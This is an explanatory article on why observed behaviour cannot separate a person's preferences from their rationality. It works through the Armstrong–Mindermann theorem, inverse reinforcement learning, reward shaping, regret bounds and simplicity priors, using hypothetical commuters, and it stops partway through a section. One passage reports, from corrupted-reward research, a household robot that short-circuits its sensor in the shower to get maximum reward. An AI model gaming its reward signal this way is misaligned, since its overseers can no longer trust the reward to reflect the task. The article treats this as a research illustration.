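# Why behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are

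## What does it mean to infer someone's preferences from behaviour?

Inferring someone's preferences from behaviour means working out what they want from what they do. People do this constantly, and several professions involve it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, marketing analysts who study coupon use, health researchers who study how doctors weigh risk against benefit in their decisions, and engineers who record expert drivers and pilots. In each case the observer has a record of choices but cannot directly see the motives behind them.

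Inferring preferences from behaviour is harder because people do not always do what best serves their own aims. A man who saves nothing for retirement may care little about his old age, or he may care a good deal and keep putting off saving, and his bank statements look the same either way. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of behaviour is not enough to separate preferences from rationality without further assumptions. Their proof needs only a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn to collect reward.

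### States, policies, rewards and planners

Ruth, a hypothetical commuter, owns a bicycle and lives on a bus route. She is always in one of two *states*: at home, about to leave for the office, or at the office, about to leave for home. In each state she has two *actions*, cycling and taking the bus. Her *policy*, written π, specifies what she does in every state she could be in. Ruth's policy is to cycle in the morning and take the bus in the evening. A real person's policy would be extremely long to describe, because a state can include the weather, their mood and everything that has happened to them so far, and because the policy also covers situations that never come up.

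Ruth's *reward function*, R, represents what she wants by giving each action in each state a numerical score, which nobody can observe. Suppose she likes fresh air in the morning and a seat in the evening. At home, cycling scores 2 and the bus 1; at the office, cycling scores 1 and the bus 2.

Something has to turn the wants into conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the *planner*, p: a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of Ruth's rationality and all of her error, including forgetfulness, impatience and false beliefs. The three objects fit together in one line:

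p(R) = π

One possible planner is perfectly rational and returns whatever policy collects the most reward in the long run. Given Ruth's scores, it returns the policy above. Another planner describes someone too tired after work to do anything but board the bus, whatever the scores. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a *compatible pair*. The observer knows π and wants to know R, but what π implies about R depends on p.

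### Why anyone would want the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) is an early formal treatment of the inverse problem for agents that act optimally.

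An alternative to inferring the reward is to copy the behaviour. This is called behavioural cloning, and it means fitting a policy to recorded demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A copy is enough for many purposes, but it fails when the surroundings change. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a machine cannot simply retrace an expert's path because the traffic is different every time. The way the driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians carries over to new traffic. Abbeel and Ng wrote that their field is founded on the assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If a railway line opens near Ruth's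 house, her old policy doesn't cover trains, but an observer who knows she likes fresh air and a seat has some basis for predicting whether she will take one.

Economists reached the same idea in a different way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of econometric models. People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a forecaster who has fitted only those rules will forecast badly after a reform.

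The other reason to infer a person's reward is to do better than the person, since a perfect copy of Ruth includes her mistakes. An observer can match an expert without knowing the expert's true reward, as Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm shows. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a situation, such as a collision or a place in the middle lane. A policy's total reward is then the same weighted sum of how often each feature occurs, with later occurrences counting for less. A policy that matches the expert's feature counts therefore earns the same total reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm searches for such a policy, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may never recover the expert's true reward. This is a defect only for an observer who wants to surpass the expert or to act somewhere other than the expert's road.

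### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), posed a version of the problem in which limited data and computation are not obstacles. In an essay republished in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, he imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the *easy* goal inference problem, because every real version is harder, and judged it wide open.

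He chose this version because he expected ordinary progress in AI to deliver good predictions of human behaviour anyway, and he wanted to know what would remain to be done after that. A table like this is just π in the notation above, so even perfect prediction gives the observer only π.

Suppose an assistant arranges Ruth's travel and has her full table. If the evening bus reflects what she wants, the assistant should buy her a season ticket. If she would rather cycle home but gives in to tiredness each evening, it should perhaps remind her at five o'clock how much she enjoys the ride. The table is the same in both cases, so the assistant's model of her mistakes determines which parts of her behaviour it keeps and which it tries to improve on. Christiano's central point is that modelling error is the main task in building a system meant to outdo the person, because a model with no account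 of error can only imitate. Engineers usually treat the error model as a correction for noise, to be added after the main task is done.

Choosing the model that predicts best, the usual remedy in machine learning, does not help here. Accuracy is the right standard for a model of what Ruth does, but it does not show which of her choices are good. Christiano also did not expect to find an answer by asking what the human brain optimises, because the most likely principled reply is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's goals. He thought cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but that it was more likely to show the question was badly posed. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally, but he doubted that designing a city or running a company is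 such a domain.

The best known of the simple models is *Boltzmann rationality*. It supposes that better actions are exponentially more likely and that errors are otherwise random. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

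The left side is the probability of action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over every action b open to the agent. The number β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0, Ruth is equally likely to take the bicycle or the bus, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. Cycling is worth 1 more than the bus in the morning, so she cycles on about 73% of mornings with β = 1 and about 95% with β = 3.

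Large errors are rare under this formula, and no error is habitual. If Ruth gave in to tiredness and took the bus every evening, an observer using the formula would conclude that she strongly preferred the bus.

### What stays ambiguous when the agent is rational

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the observer knows that the planner is perfectly rational, or Boltzmann-rational with a given β. Some of the differences between these reward functions do not matter.

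Adding 5 to all four of Ruth's scores improves every option equally, so she has no reason to change what she does. This assumes the process never ends. If an action could end it, a bonus for every step would be a reason to keep going. Multiplying all four scores by 100 also leaves a perfectly rational Ruth's behaviour unchanged. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that, for rewards attached to states, R and αR + c lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment when α is positive. They compare choosing between such rewards to choosing between dollars and cents. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes a Boltzmann-rational agent more consistent, but dividing β by 100 at the same time restores the old behaviour exactly. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *representational*. No experiment can remove it, but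 none needs to, at least as long as nobody wants to add Ruth's rewards to other people's.

A less obvious change goes by the name of *potential shaping*. Assign to each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and alter the reward for a step from s to the next state s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it is delayed. If Ruth's γ is 0.9, Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(office) = 10, then every trip to the office gains her 9 points and every trip home loses her 10.

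| State | Action | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Bicycle | 2 | 11 |
| Home | Bus | 1 | 10 |
| Office | Bicycle | 1 | −9 |
| Office | Bus | 2 | −8 |

The two columns give Ruth very different preferences. Under R₁ she is mildly content with both journeys, while under R₂ she loves going to work and dreads coming home. She behaves identically under both because the 9 points she gains in the morning exactly offset the 10 she will lose in the evening, since 10 points one step away are worth 9 now. The added terms cancel in this way along any route, leaving only an amount that depends on where she starts and that her actions can't change. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that no other change except rescaling is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

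Whether shaping is harmless outside the daily commute depends on whether the scores take the destination of each step into account. In the formula they do, so the two rewards lead to the same choices in every environment with the same discount factor, and it doesn't matter which of them is true. The table leaves the destination out and scores only the state and the action, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. The extra 9 points are then awarded for leaving home, even when leaving home no longer leads to the office. If roadworks turn the morning bus round and bring Ruth back to her own door, she still cycles to work under R₁. Under R₂ she boards the bus every time and never reaches the office, because an endless run of 10s, discounted, comes to 100, while the ordinary commute comes to 20.

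An observer can resolve this ambiguity by also watching Ruth during the roadworks. Cao and colleagues analysed the general problem for agents that choose noisily, using a model closely related to Boltzmann rationality in which the observer knows the amount of noise. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. Ruth's reward has four numbers and her policy supplies two, so the potentials of home and office remain unknown. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the agent in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, determines the reward up to the harmless constant, provided the second differs enough from the first. By their criterion, observing Ruth under both the normal timetable and the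 roadworks is enough.

A perfectly rational agent reveals less about its preferences in any one environment than a noisy one. If the morning score for cycling rises from 2 to 200, a perfectly rational Ruth behaves the same, whereas the frequency of a noisy Ruth's lapses shows how much she prefers the bicycle. Amin and Singh worked with perfectly rational agents and call this sort of gap *experimental* unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a maze always walks to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, but less. Moving the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four makes the agent go to y instead, which shows that y has value and roughly how much.

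Amin and Singh proved that if an experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, the number of experiments needed to estimate how much an agent values each state grows only as the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error on a scale from 0 to 1. The method first finds the agent's best and worst states by direct comparison. For each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a lottery between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations on ten-by-ten mazes in which they could move only the walls. One square was worth 10 points and five were worth 1 point each. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 points on its worst square.

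Varied environments help only if they differ in the right ways, though. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports, from 200 randomly drawn layouts, that how much ambiguity remains depends on the layout. Skalse and colleagues proved a stricter limit for rewards that depend on where a step leads. Wherever an action's consequences differ in a second environment, an observer who has seen only the first cannot rule out any values for the reward there, because some reward with those values fits the first environment perfectly.

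No experiment on a perfectly rational agent can rule out the possibility that it cares about nothing. Such an agent finds all actions equally good, so it might do anything, including exactly what Ruth does. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition, requiring their method to find the right reward only for agents that care about something. So when we know how rational an agent is, more observation resolves most of the ambiguities that matter, and those that remain are largely about the units used to measure reward.

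All of these results assume that p is known. When Ruth still boards the bus during the roadworks, an observer who knows she is rational learns something about her tastes, but one who doesn't know this could equally conclude that she boards out of habit, without looking at the sign. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add another kind of ambiguity, which comes from unknown rationality, and warn that watching the agent in many environments may not remove it. This raises the question of how much an observer can infer about R from π when p is also unknown.

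## Why does every set of preferences fit the same behaviour?

When an observer assumes nothing about the planner, Ruth's policy reveals nothing about her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a theorem with two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p, and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

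Like Christiano, they give the observer the person's whole policy from the start, so watching for longer would add no information. Their reward functions give scores between −1 and 1, which is only a choice of units, and their policies pick one definite action in each state. In a footnote, they extend the results to people whose choices depend on their whole history or look random, because a richer description of the state can account for both.

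The claim about reward functions holds because a planner that returns π for every reward function also returns π for R. For example, a neighbour might insist that Ruth loathes cycling, so that R gives the bicycle −1 and the bus 1 in both states. A planner that returns "bicycle in the morning, bus in the evening" for every reward function would still produce Ruth's behaviour from that R. The claim about planners is true by definition. If p can produce π at all, it produces π from some reward function, and that function can serve as R. This puts a mild limit on p, since a planner that returns "bus" for every reward function cannot be Ruth's, because she cycles in the morning.

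Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result does not depend on the implausible planner that produces the same policy whatever its owner wants. Suppose each of Ruth's four scores can only be 0 or 1. There are then 16 possible reward functions and four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce Ruth's actual policy, and only one of those billion or so produces it for every reward function. Because the share is the same for all 16 reward functions, an observer who starts out thinking all planners equally likely, whatever Ruth wants, learns nothing about what she wants from seeing her policy. The observer learns little about the planner either, because about 99% of planners produce Ruth's policy from at least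 one of the 16 reward functions.

Armstrong and Mindermann express the same point as a formula for the probability of the behaviour given the reward:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so calculating it requires P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. In Ruth's case, if P(p) is uniform, P(π | R) is a quarter for every R. Behaviour can be evidence for one reward function over another only if the observer already considers some planners more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

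### Three pairs that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann also build three planner–reward pairs, called *degenerate pairs*, from the policy alone. Their method works for any person.

The *indifferent* planner, p_π, is the one from the proof, which returns π for every reward function. It is paired with the reward function that gives 0 to everything, and the pair is compatible because p_π(0) = π. On this account Ruth wants nothing, and she travels to work only because her planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

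The *greedy* planner, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, regardless of what happens next. We can pair it with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to the action that the policy π prescribes in each state and 0 to every other action. The prescribed action then always has the highest reward, so p_g(R_π) = π. On this account, Ruth wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.

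The last pair needs a definition. For any planner p, the planner −p reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then plans as p would:

−p(R) = p(−R)

The *anti-greedy* planner, −p_g, picks the action with the lowest score. Paired with −R_π, it gives −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. On this account, Ruth always does what she least wants to do.

| State | Action | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π |
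|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Bicycle (her choice) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Home | Bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office | Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office | Bus (her choice) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The double negation works on any compatible pair, including sensible ones. If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = π. So for any account of Ruth that an observer finds convincing, another account that gives her the opposite wants fits her behaviour just as well.

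The three pairs also differ in their *regret*, the reward that Ruth loses by following her own policy instead of the best one for her reward function. Regret is zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs. For the anti-greedy pair, a footnote in the paper gives −1 at each step, but by the paper's definition it should be +1. The best policy under −R_π avoids everything Ruth does and collects 0 per step, while Ruth collects −1, so her regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. The error doesn't affect the footnote's point that the degenerate pairs contain no detailed information about where a person goes wrong.

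### Tiredness as a taste or as a mistake

The same ambiguity affects descriptions that people do give of their friends, unlike degenerate pairs. Daniel, another hypothetical person, exercises in the evening when he is rested and watches television when he is tired. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that his choice on one evening has no effect on the next.

Account A treats tiredness as a source of error. Exercise is always worth 0.8 to Daniel and television 0.3, but when he is tired he undervalues exercise by 0.6. On rested evenings he compares 0.8 with 0.3 and exercises. On tired evenings exercise seems worth only 0.2, so he turns on the television.

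In Account B, tiredness changes what Daniel wants. He is fully rational, and he values exercise at 0.8 when rested but only 0.2 when tired. He values television at 0.3 either way. He makes the same two comparisons and the same two choices.

Account C is account A with both parts negated. Exercise is worth −0.8 and television −0.3, so Daniel dislikes both and dislikes exercise more. His planner reverses the signs, restoring the scores to 0.8 and 0.3, and then applies the same penalty for tiredness. He again exercises when rested and watches television when tired.

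An assistant that wants to help Daniel, and is able to influence his evenings, needs to know which account is right.

| Account | Loss per rested evening | Loss per tired evening | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tiredness misleads him | 0 | 0.5 | Get him to exercise when tired |
| B: he is fully rational | 0 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| C: A with both parts negated | 0.5 | 0 | Get him to watch television when rested |
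| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 0 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | 1 | 1 | Reverse both habits |

If the assistant acts on account A but B is true, it sends Daniel to the gym on evenings when he would be better off on the sofa, and he loses 0.1 each time. If it acts on B but A is true, he loses 0.5 every evening he is tired, indefinitely.

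Accounts A and B are the ends of a continuous range. A attributes the whole 0.6 difference to the planner, and B attributes it all to the reward. An observer could also split it, treating an amount x as real dislike and the rest as distortion. Exercise on a tired evening is then worth 0.8 − x to Daniel but still seems to be worth 0.2, so his behaviour is identical for every x from 0 to 0.6. The right advice does depend on x, because he would be better off exercising if x is below 0.5 and watching television if it is above 0.5.

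Occasional lapses helped the observer when the planner was known, but they do not help here. Suppose Daniel chooses by the Boltzmann formula, applied to how the options seem to him, with β = 10. He then exercises on about 99% of rested evenings and watches television on about 73% of tired ones, again whatever the value of x. From these percentages an observer can work out that television seems 0.1 better than exercise to Daniel when he is tired, but not how much of the drop in exercise's appeal is an illusion.

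Researchers interpret this formula in different ways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, shows that both fields arrive at the same choice probabilities. In the economists' models, a person always picks the best option, and choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. Daniel exercises on 27% of tired evenings because something the observer cannot see, such as a quarrel at home, makes the gym the better option on those evenings. In the IRL literature, researchers often derive the formula by adding a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward, as if people liked unpredictability for its own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the formula as a model of error, in which the 27% are lapses. All three interpretations predict the same percentages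 but differ on how often Daniel gets what he wants.

### An agent with two buttons

Armstrong had made the argument before the paper appeared, in the essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017). The essay describes an agent, H, that presses one of two buttons, B(0) or B(1), on every turn. H starts with B(0) and switches buttons each time an outsider presses a third button, X. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's entire program, so the observer has nothing more to find out about it.

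Armstrong suggests three reward functions for H. Under R(0), H wants to press B(0) as often as possible, and X overrides that wish, as coercive brain surgery might override a person's. Under R(1), H wants to press B(1), and X frees it to do so, as if from tiresome social obligations. Under R(2), H wants to press B(0) when X has been pressed an even number of times and B(1) when the number is odd. Here X changes what gives H pleasure, and H is always rational.

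Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth turn. H presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times. With one point for each desired press, H scores 4 out of 10 under R(0), 6 under R(1) and 10 under R(2). A well-meaning outsider should never press X if H's reward is R(0), and should press it once before the first turn if the reward is R(1). If the reward is R(2), pressing X makes no difference to H's score.

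H is a very simple machine, but Armstrong thinks every human has something like button X. Drugs, surgery and milder forms of manipulation can all change what a person does. An observer has to decide whether the new behaviour reflects what the person now wants or results from interference, and the behaviour fits both explanations.

Readers of the essay doubted that H has preferences. One wrote that H is even less like a person than a thermostat is, since a thermostat measures the temperature and acts to change it. Another asked what a retractable pen wants, since pressing its button also changes what it does, and suggested that the framework does not apply to such things. This reader thought a reward function properly belongs to an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action that scores best, as a chess program does. Armstrong replied that H was an example and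 not a proof, and that many human values, especially those people have not examined, behave much like H and its buttons.

The objection is fair when applied to H, which has no model of the world and may well want nothing. But the ambiguity remains, as Armstrong shows in another reply. A chess program that goes to great lengths to keep its bishops might aim to keep them, or it might aim to win and overvalue bishops because someone programmed it badly. Both interpretations are possible even though the program predicts consequences and picks the best-scoring move.

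### Why more observation does not help

New mazes helped Amin and Singh because they knew their agent was rational, so an observer could rule out any reward function that predicted the wrong move. If the observer doesn't know how the agent plans, they can keep that reward function and conclude instead that the agent made a mistake.

Behaviour in many environments can be treated as a single policy. Suppose an observer watches Ruth under the normal timetable, during the roadworks and after the railway opens. If each state records which environment she is in, "at home, normal timetable" and "at home, roadworks" are different states, and her behaviour in all three environments is one policy on the larger set of states. The theorem holds for every policy, so it holds for this one. It would still hold if the observer watched her in every possible environment, because her behaviour would still be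 a single policy.

Suppose an experimenter arranges for a friend to wait for Daniel at the gym, and he now goes even when he is tired. A supporter of account A explains that company reduces the effect of tiredness on his judgement, so exercise seems only 0.3 worse than it is and comes out at 0.5, ahead of television. A supporter of account B explains that company makes exercise on a tired evening worth 0.3 more, which also brings it to 0.5. Each supporter can explain the new behaviour by adding a detail, without giving up any of the original account. To make progress, the experimenter would have to limit the details that either side may add, for example by insisting that tiredness distorts Daniel's judgement by the same amount in every situation. That is an assumption about the planner, and it has to come from outside the experiment.

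Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for an observer who sees a person's choices but not how they turn out. Their simulated user chooses repeatedly between options that each succeed with a fixed, unknown probability, and learns from experience which is best. A biased user misperceives some outcomes. For example, suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, and the user notices 90% of successes but mistakes 30% of failures for successes. The options then appear to this user to succeed 78% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed at those rates will make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long the observer watches, provided that both users start with the same beliefs. Different success rates can therefore compensate for a bias in the same way that different rewards can.

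Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can learn more by intervening. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user stops choosing it. A user with strong confirmation bias who is already confident in the option discounts its failures and keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, the observer can tell these two users apart with as little error as they like after a limited number of forced failures. The test depends on the model's assumption that everyone wants successes and users differ only in how they perceive them. A person who keeps choosing a failing option because they are fond of it would look just like the biased user. Even within the model, the observer learns nothing from forced failures when a bias does not depend on the user's beliefs and consists only in overlooking some successes, because biased and unbiased users then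 see the failures the same way.

Another possibility is to watch people improve. A reader of Armstrong's essay imagined a toddler who is offered a cupcake and a cricket and at first puts the cricket in its mouth. By the fiftieth time, it reliably picks the cupcake. This is evidence that it prefers cupcakes, if the observer assumes that people learn from experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out how far such reasoning can go. They write that any guarantee requires some assumption about how the learner learns and chooses, and they compare two such assumptions.

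If the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can find the learner's best option by guessing at each step that it is the one chosen last time. The total error of this method is at most 1 more than the learner's total regret. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can determine in general how much better the best option is than the others. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann-rational choice with a known β, the observer can also recover the sizes of the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the learner picks each option.

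From the same sequence of choices, an observer can learn either only the toddler's favourite food or its whole scale of preferences, depending on what the observer assumes about toddlers. An observer who assumes nothing also cannot rule out that the toddler loves crickets and is getting steadily worse at picking them up.

### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant that cannot find out what Ruth wants may still have to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a regret bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show that no policy, however cautious, does tolerably well whatever she wants.

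Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The robot might distrust the shower reading and bake cakes instead. But if any kind of corruption is possible, the shower readings might be correct and the cake readings false, and the robot cannot tell which is the case. The assistant is in the same position with Ruth, whose behaviour corresponds to the robot's readings and whose planner corresponds to the fault in the sensor.

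Let π now stand for the policy that the assistant follows. Its regret for a reward function R is the reward that the best policy would collect minus the reward that π collects:

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

The bound applies to every policy π:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

The left side is the regret of the assistant's policy if Ruth's wants are the worst possible ones for that policy. The right side is half the largest regret that any policy could have for any reward function. So whatever policy the assistant follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

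The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Let B be the most any policy can collect under R, and W the least. If the assistant's policy collects G under R, its regret is B − G. Under −R the same policy collects −G and the best possible total is −W, so its regret is G − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, the largest regret any policy can have under R, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Taking the R with the widest gap between B and W gives the bound. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1 and pair R with 1 − R, but the argument is the same. Ruth's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so the assistant cannot avoid the bound by studying her first.

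In the simplest case, the assistant makes a single choice for Ruth, bicycle or bus, and her score for each can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst outcome is choosing an option that scores −1 when the other scores 1, which gives a regret of 2. An assistant that always picks the same option risks this outcome. An assistant that tosses a fair coin scores 0 on average in the same situation, when it could have scored 1, so its regret is 1, half of the worst. A biased coin has a higher worst-case regret. If it picks the bicycle with probability q, the worst-case regret is the larger of 2q and 2(1 − q), which is smallest when q is a half.

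Over a longer period, alternating between options can replace tossing a coin. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a related theorem with an agent that moves between two states. The true reward may be for being in either state. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

An assistant that knows everything about Ruth's behaviour but assumes nothing about her planner can therefore offer her no better guarantee than a stranger tossing a coin. This describes the worst case and gives no reason to think that case likely. Regret is also a harsh measure here. An assistant that simply did what Ruth would have done anyway would leave her no worse off, but it could have the largest regret possible, because her reward function might give −1 to everything she does and 1 to every alternative. Regret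 counts failing to help the same as doing harm, and people deciding whether to trust an assistant would usually want to distinguish the two.

Systems in practical use avoid the bound by relying on an assumption about the planner. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application of IRL, in which researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The researchers, like most in the field, assumed that people choose more or less rationally. That may well be close enough to the truth for route choice, but they could not have established it from the trips.

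Computer scientists call results of this type *no-free-lunch theorems*, because they show that no method can do well on every problem without assumptions about which problems will come up. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference objected that the regret bound was not new, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved it under the same assumptions. After reading their reply, the reviewer still saw little novelty in the bound and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more weight on their argument about simplicity. In the published version, they credit the bound to Everitt and colleagues. They write that such a result is unsurprising without assumptions about the planner, and that the usual way out is to prefer simpler explanations.

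## Why does preferring the simplest explanation not settle it?

No-free-lunch theorems rarely trouble working scientists, who don't share the theorems' assumption that every possibility is equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, use the colour of the sky as an example. If every sequence of daily colours is equally likely, then after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue, because a sequence that turns green tomorrow fits the record as well as one that stays blue. People who expect blue are relying on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

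An observer could treat Ruth the same way. The observer could learn nothing about her wants from her policy because each of her 4.3 billion possible planners had the same weight. If simpler accounts of her had more weight, the most weight might go to the *intended pair*, the account that people would accept as a fair description of her wants and errors. Armstrong mentions in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that this at first seemed a promising solution. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that it is not a solution.

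### How a preference for simplicity works

To apply Occam's razor exactly, we need a measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a chosen programming language. Lattimore and Hutter compare a string of a million 1s with the results of a million coin tosses. A very short program can print the 1s, but the coin tosses would probably take about a million bits because the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

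A *simplicity prior* turns these lengths into probabilities by giving x a weight of 2^(−K(x)), so each extra bit halves the weight. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, they would produce any particular program of n bits with probability 2^(−n). The prior is therefore roughly what we should believe about the output of a program we know nothing about. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) uses this interpretation to defend the halving.

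Under this prior, a thousand years of blue skies is good evidence that the next day will be blue too. A program for "blue every day" is short, but a program for "blue until a certain day, then green" also has to specify the day, which takes between 18 and 19 bits for one day in a thousand years. The prior therefore makes such a sequence hundreds of thousands of times less likely than permanent blue.

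The uniform assumption is also wrong for most data people care about. At most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, so data drawn uniformly at random would almost never compress. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the labels in two standard image collections and in most of the data tables they tried. The labels shrank so much that the researchers could rule out, with extremely high confidence, that they were random.

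Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an ideal Occam's razor would pick out the intended pair. Their observer has unlimited data and computing power, so the practical limits of a simplicity prior don't affect their question. One such limit is that nobody can compute the prior exactly, though *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes ways to approximate it. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter proved another: even under this prior, no computable method for finding a function's highest point does much better on average than random search.

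### Turning any account into a degenerate one

Their argument starts from six operations, each of which a short program can carry out for any person whatever.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| (p, R) → p(R) | Runs the planner on the reward function to get the policy |
| π → p_π | Turns a policy into the indifferent planner, which always returns that policy |
| p → (p, 0) | Pairs a planner with the zero reward |
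| π → R_π | Turns a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it |
| R → (p_g, R) | Pairs a reward function with the greedy planner |
| (p, R) → (−p, −R) | Negates both parts of a pair |

Chaining these operations gives four longer maps, each of which starts from a planner–reward pair and ends at another pair with the same policy:

- (p, R) → π → p_π → (p_π, 0)
- (p, R) → π → R_π → (p_g, R_π)
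- (p, R) → π → R_π → (p_g, R_π) → (−p_g, −R_π)
- (p, R) → (−p, −R)

In account A, for example, tiredness makes Daniel undervalue exercise. The second map first runs this account to get his choices on rested and tired evenings. It then builds a reward function that gives 1 to exactly those choices, and finally attaches the greedy planner. The result makes the same predictions as account A, but it no longer includes the values of exercise and television or the idea that Daniel makes a mistake when he is tired. An observer can convert any account of a person, good or bad, into a degenerate one like this by adding a few lines of code.

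### The two propositions

How many bits those few lines take depends on the programming language. Write K_L for Kolmogorov complexity in a language L, and let F stand for any of the four maps. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the maps ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits:

K_L(F(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and every map F

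Two results follow almost at once, numbered 7 and 8 in the published paper.

In a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). To prove this, let (p\*, R\*) be the simplest compatible pair. Compatibility means that p\*(R\*) = π, so applying the first three maps to this pair produces the three degenerate pairs for π. By the definition of c-reasonable, each map adds at most c bits to the length of the pair.

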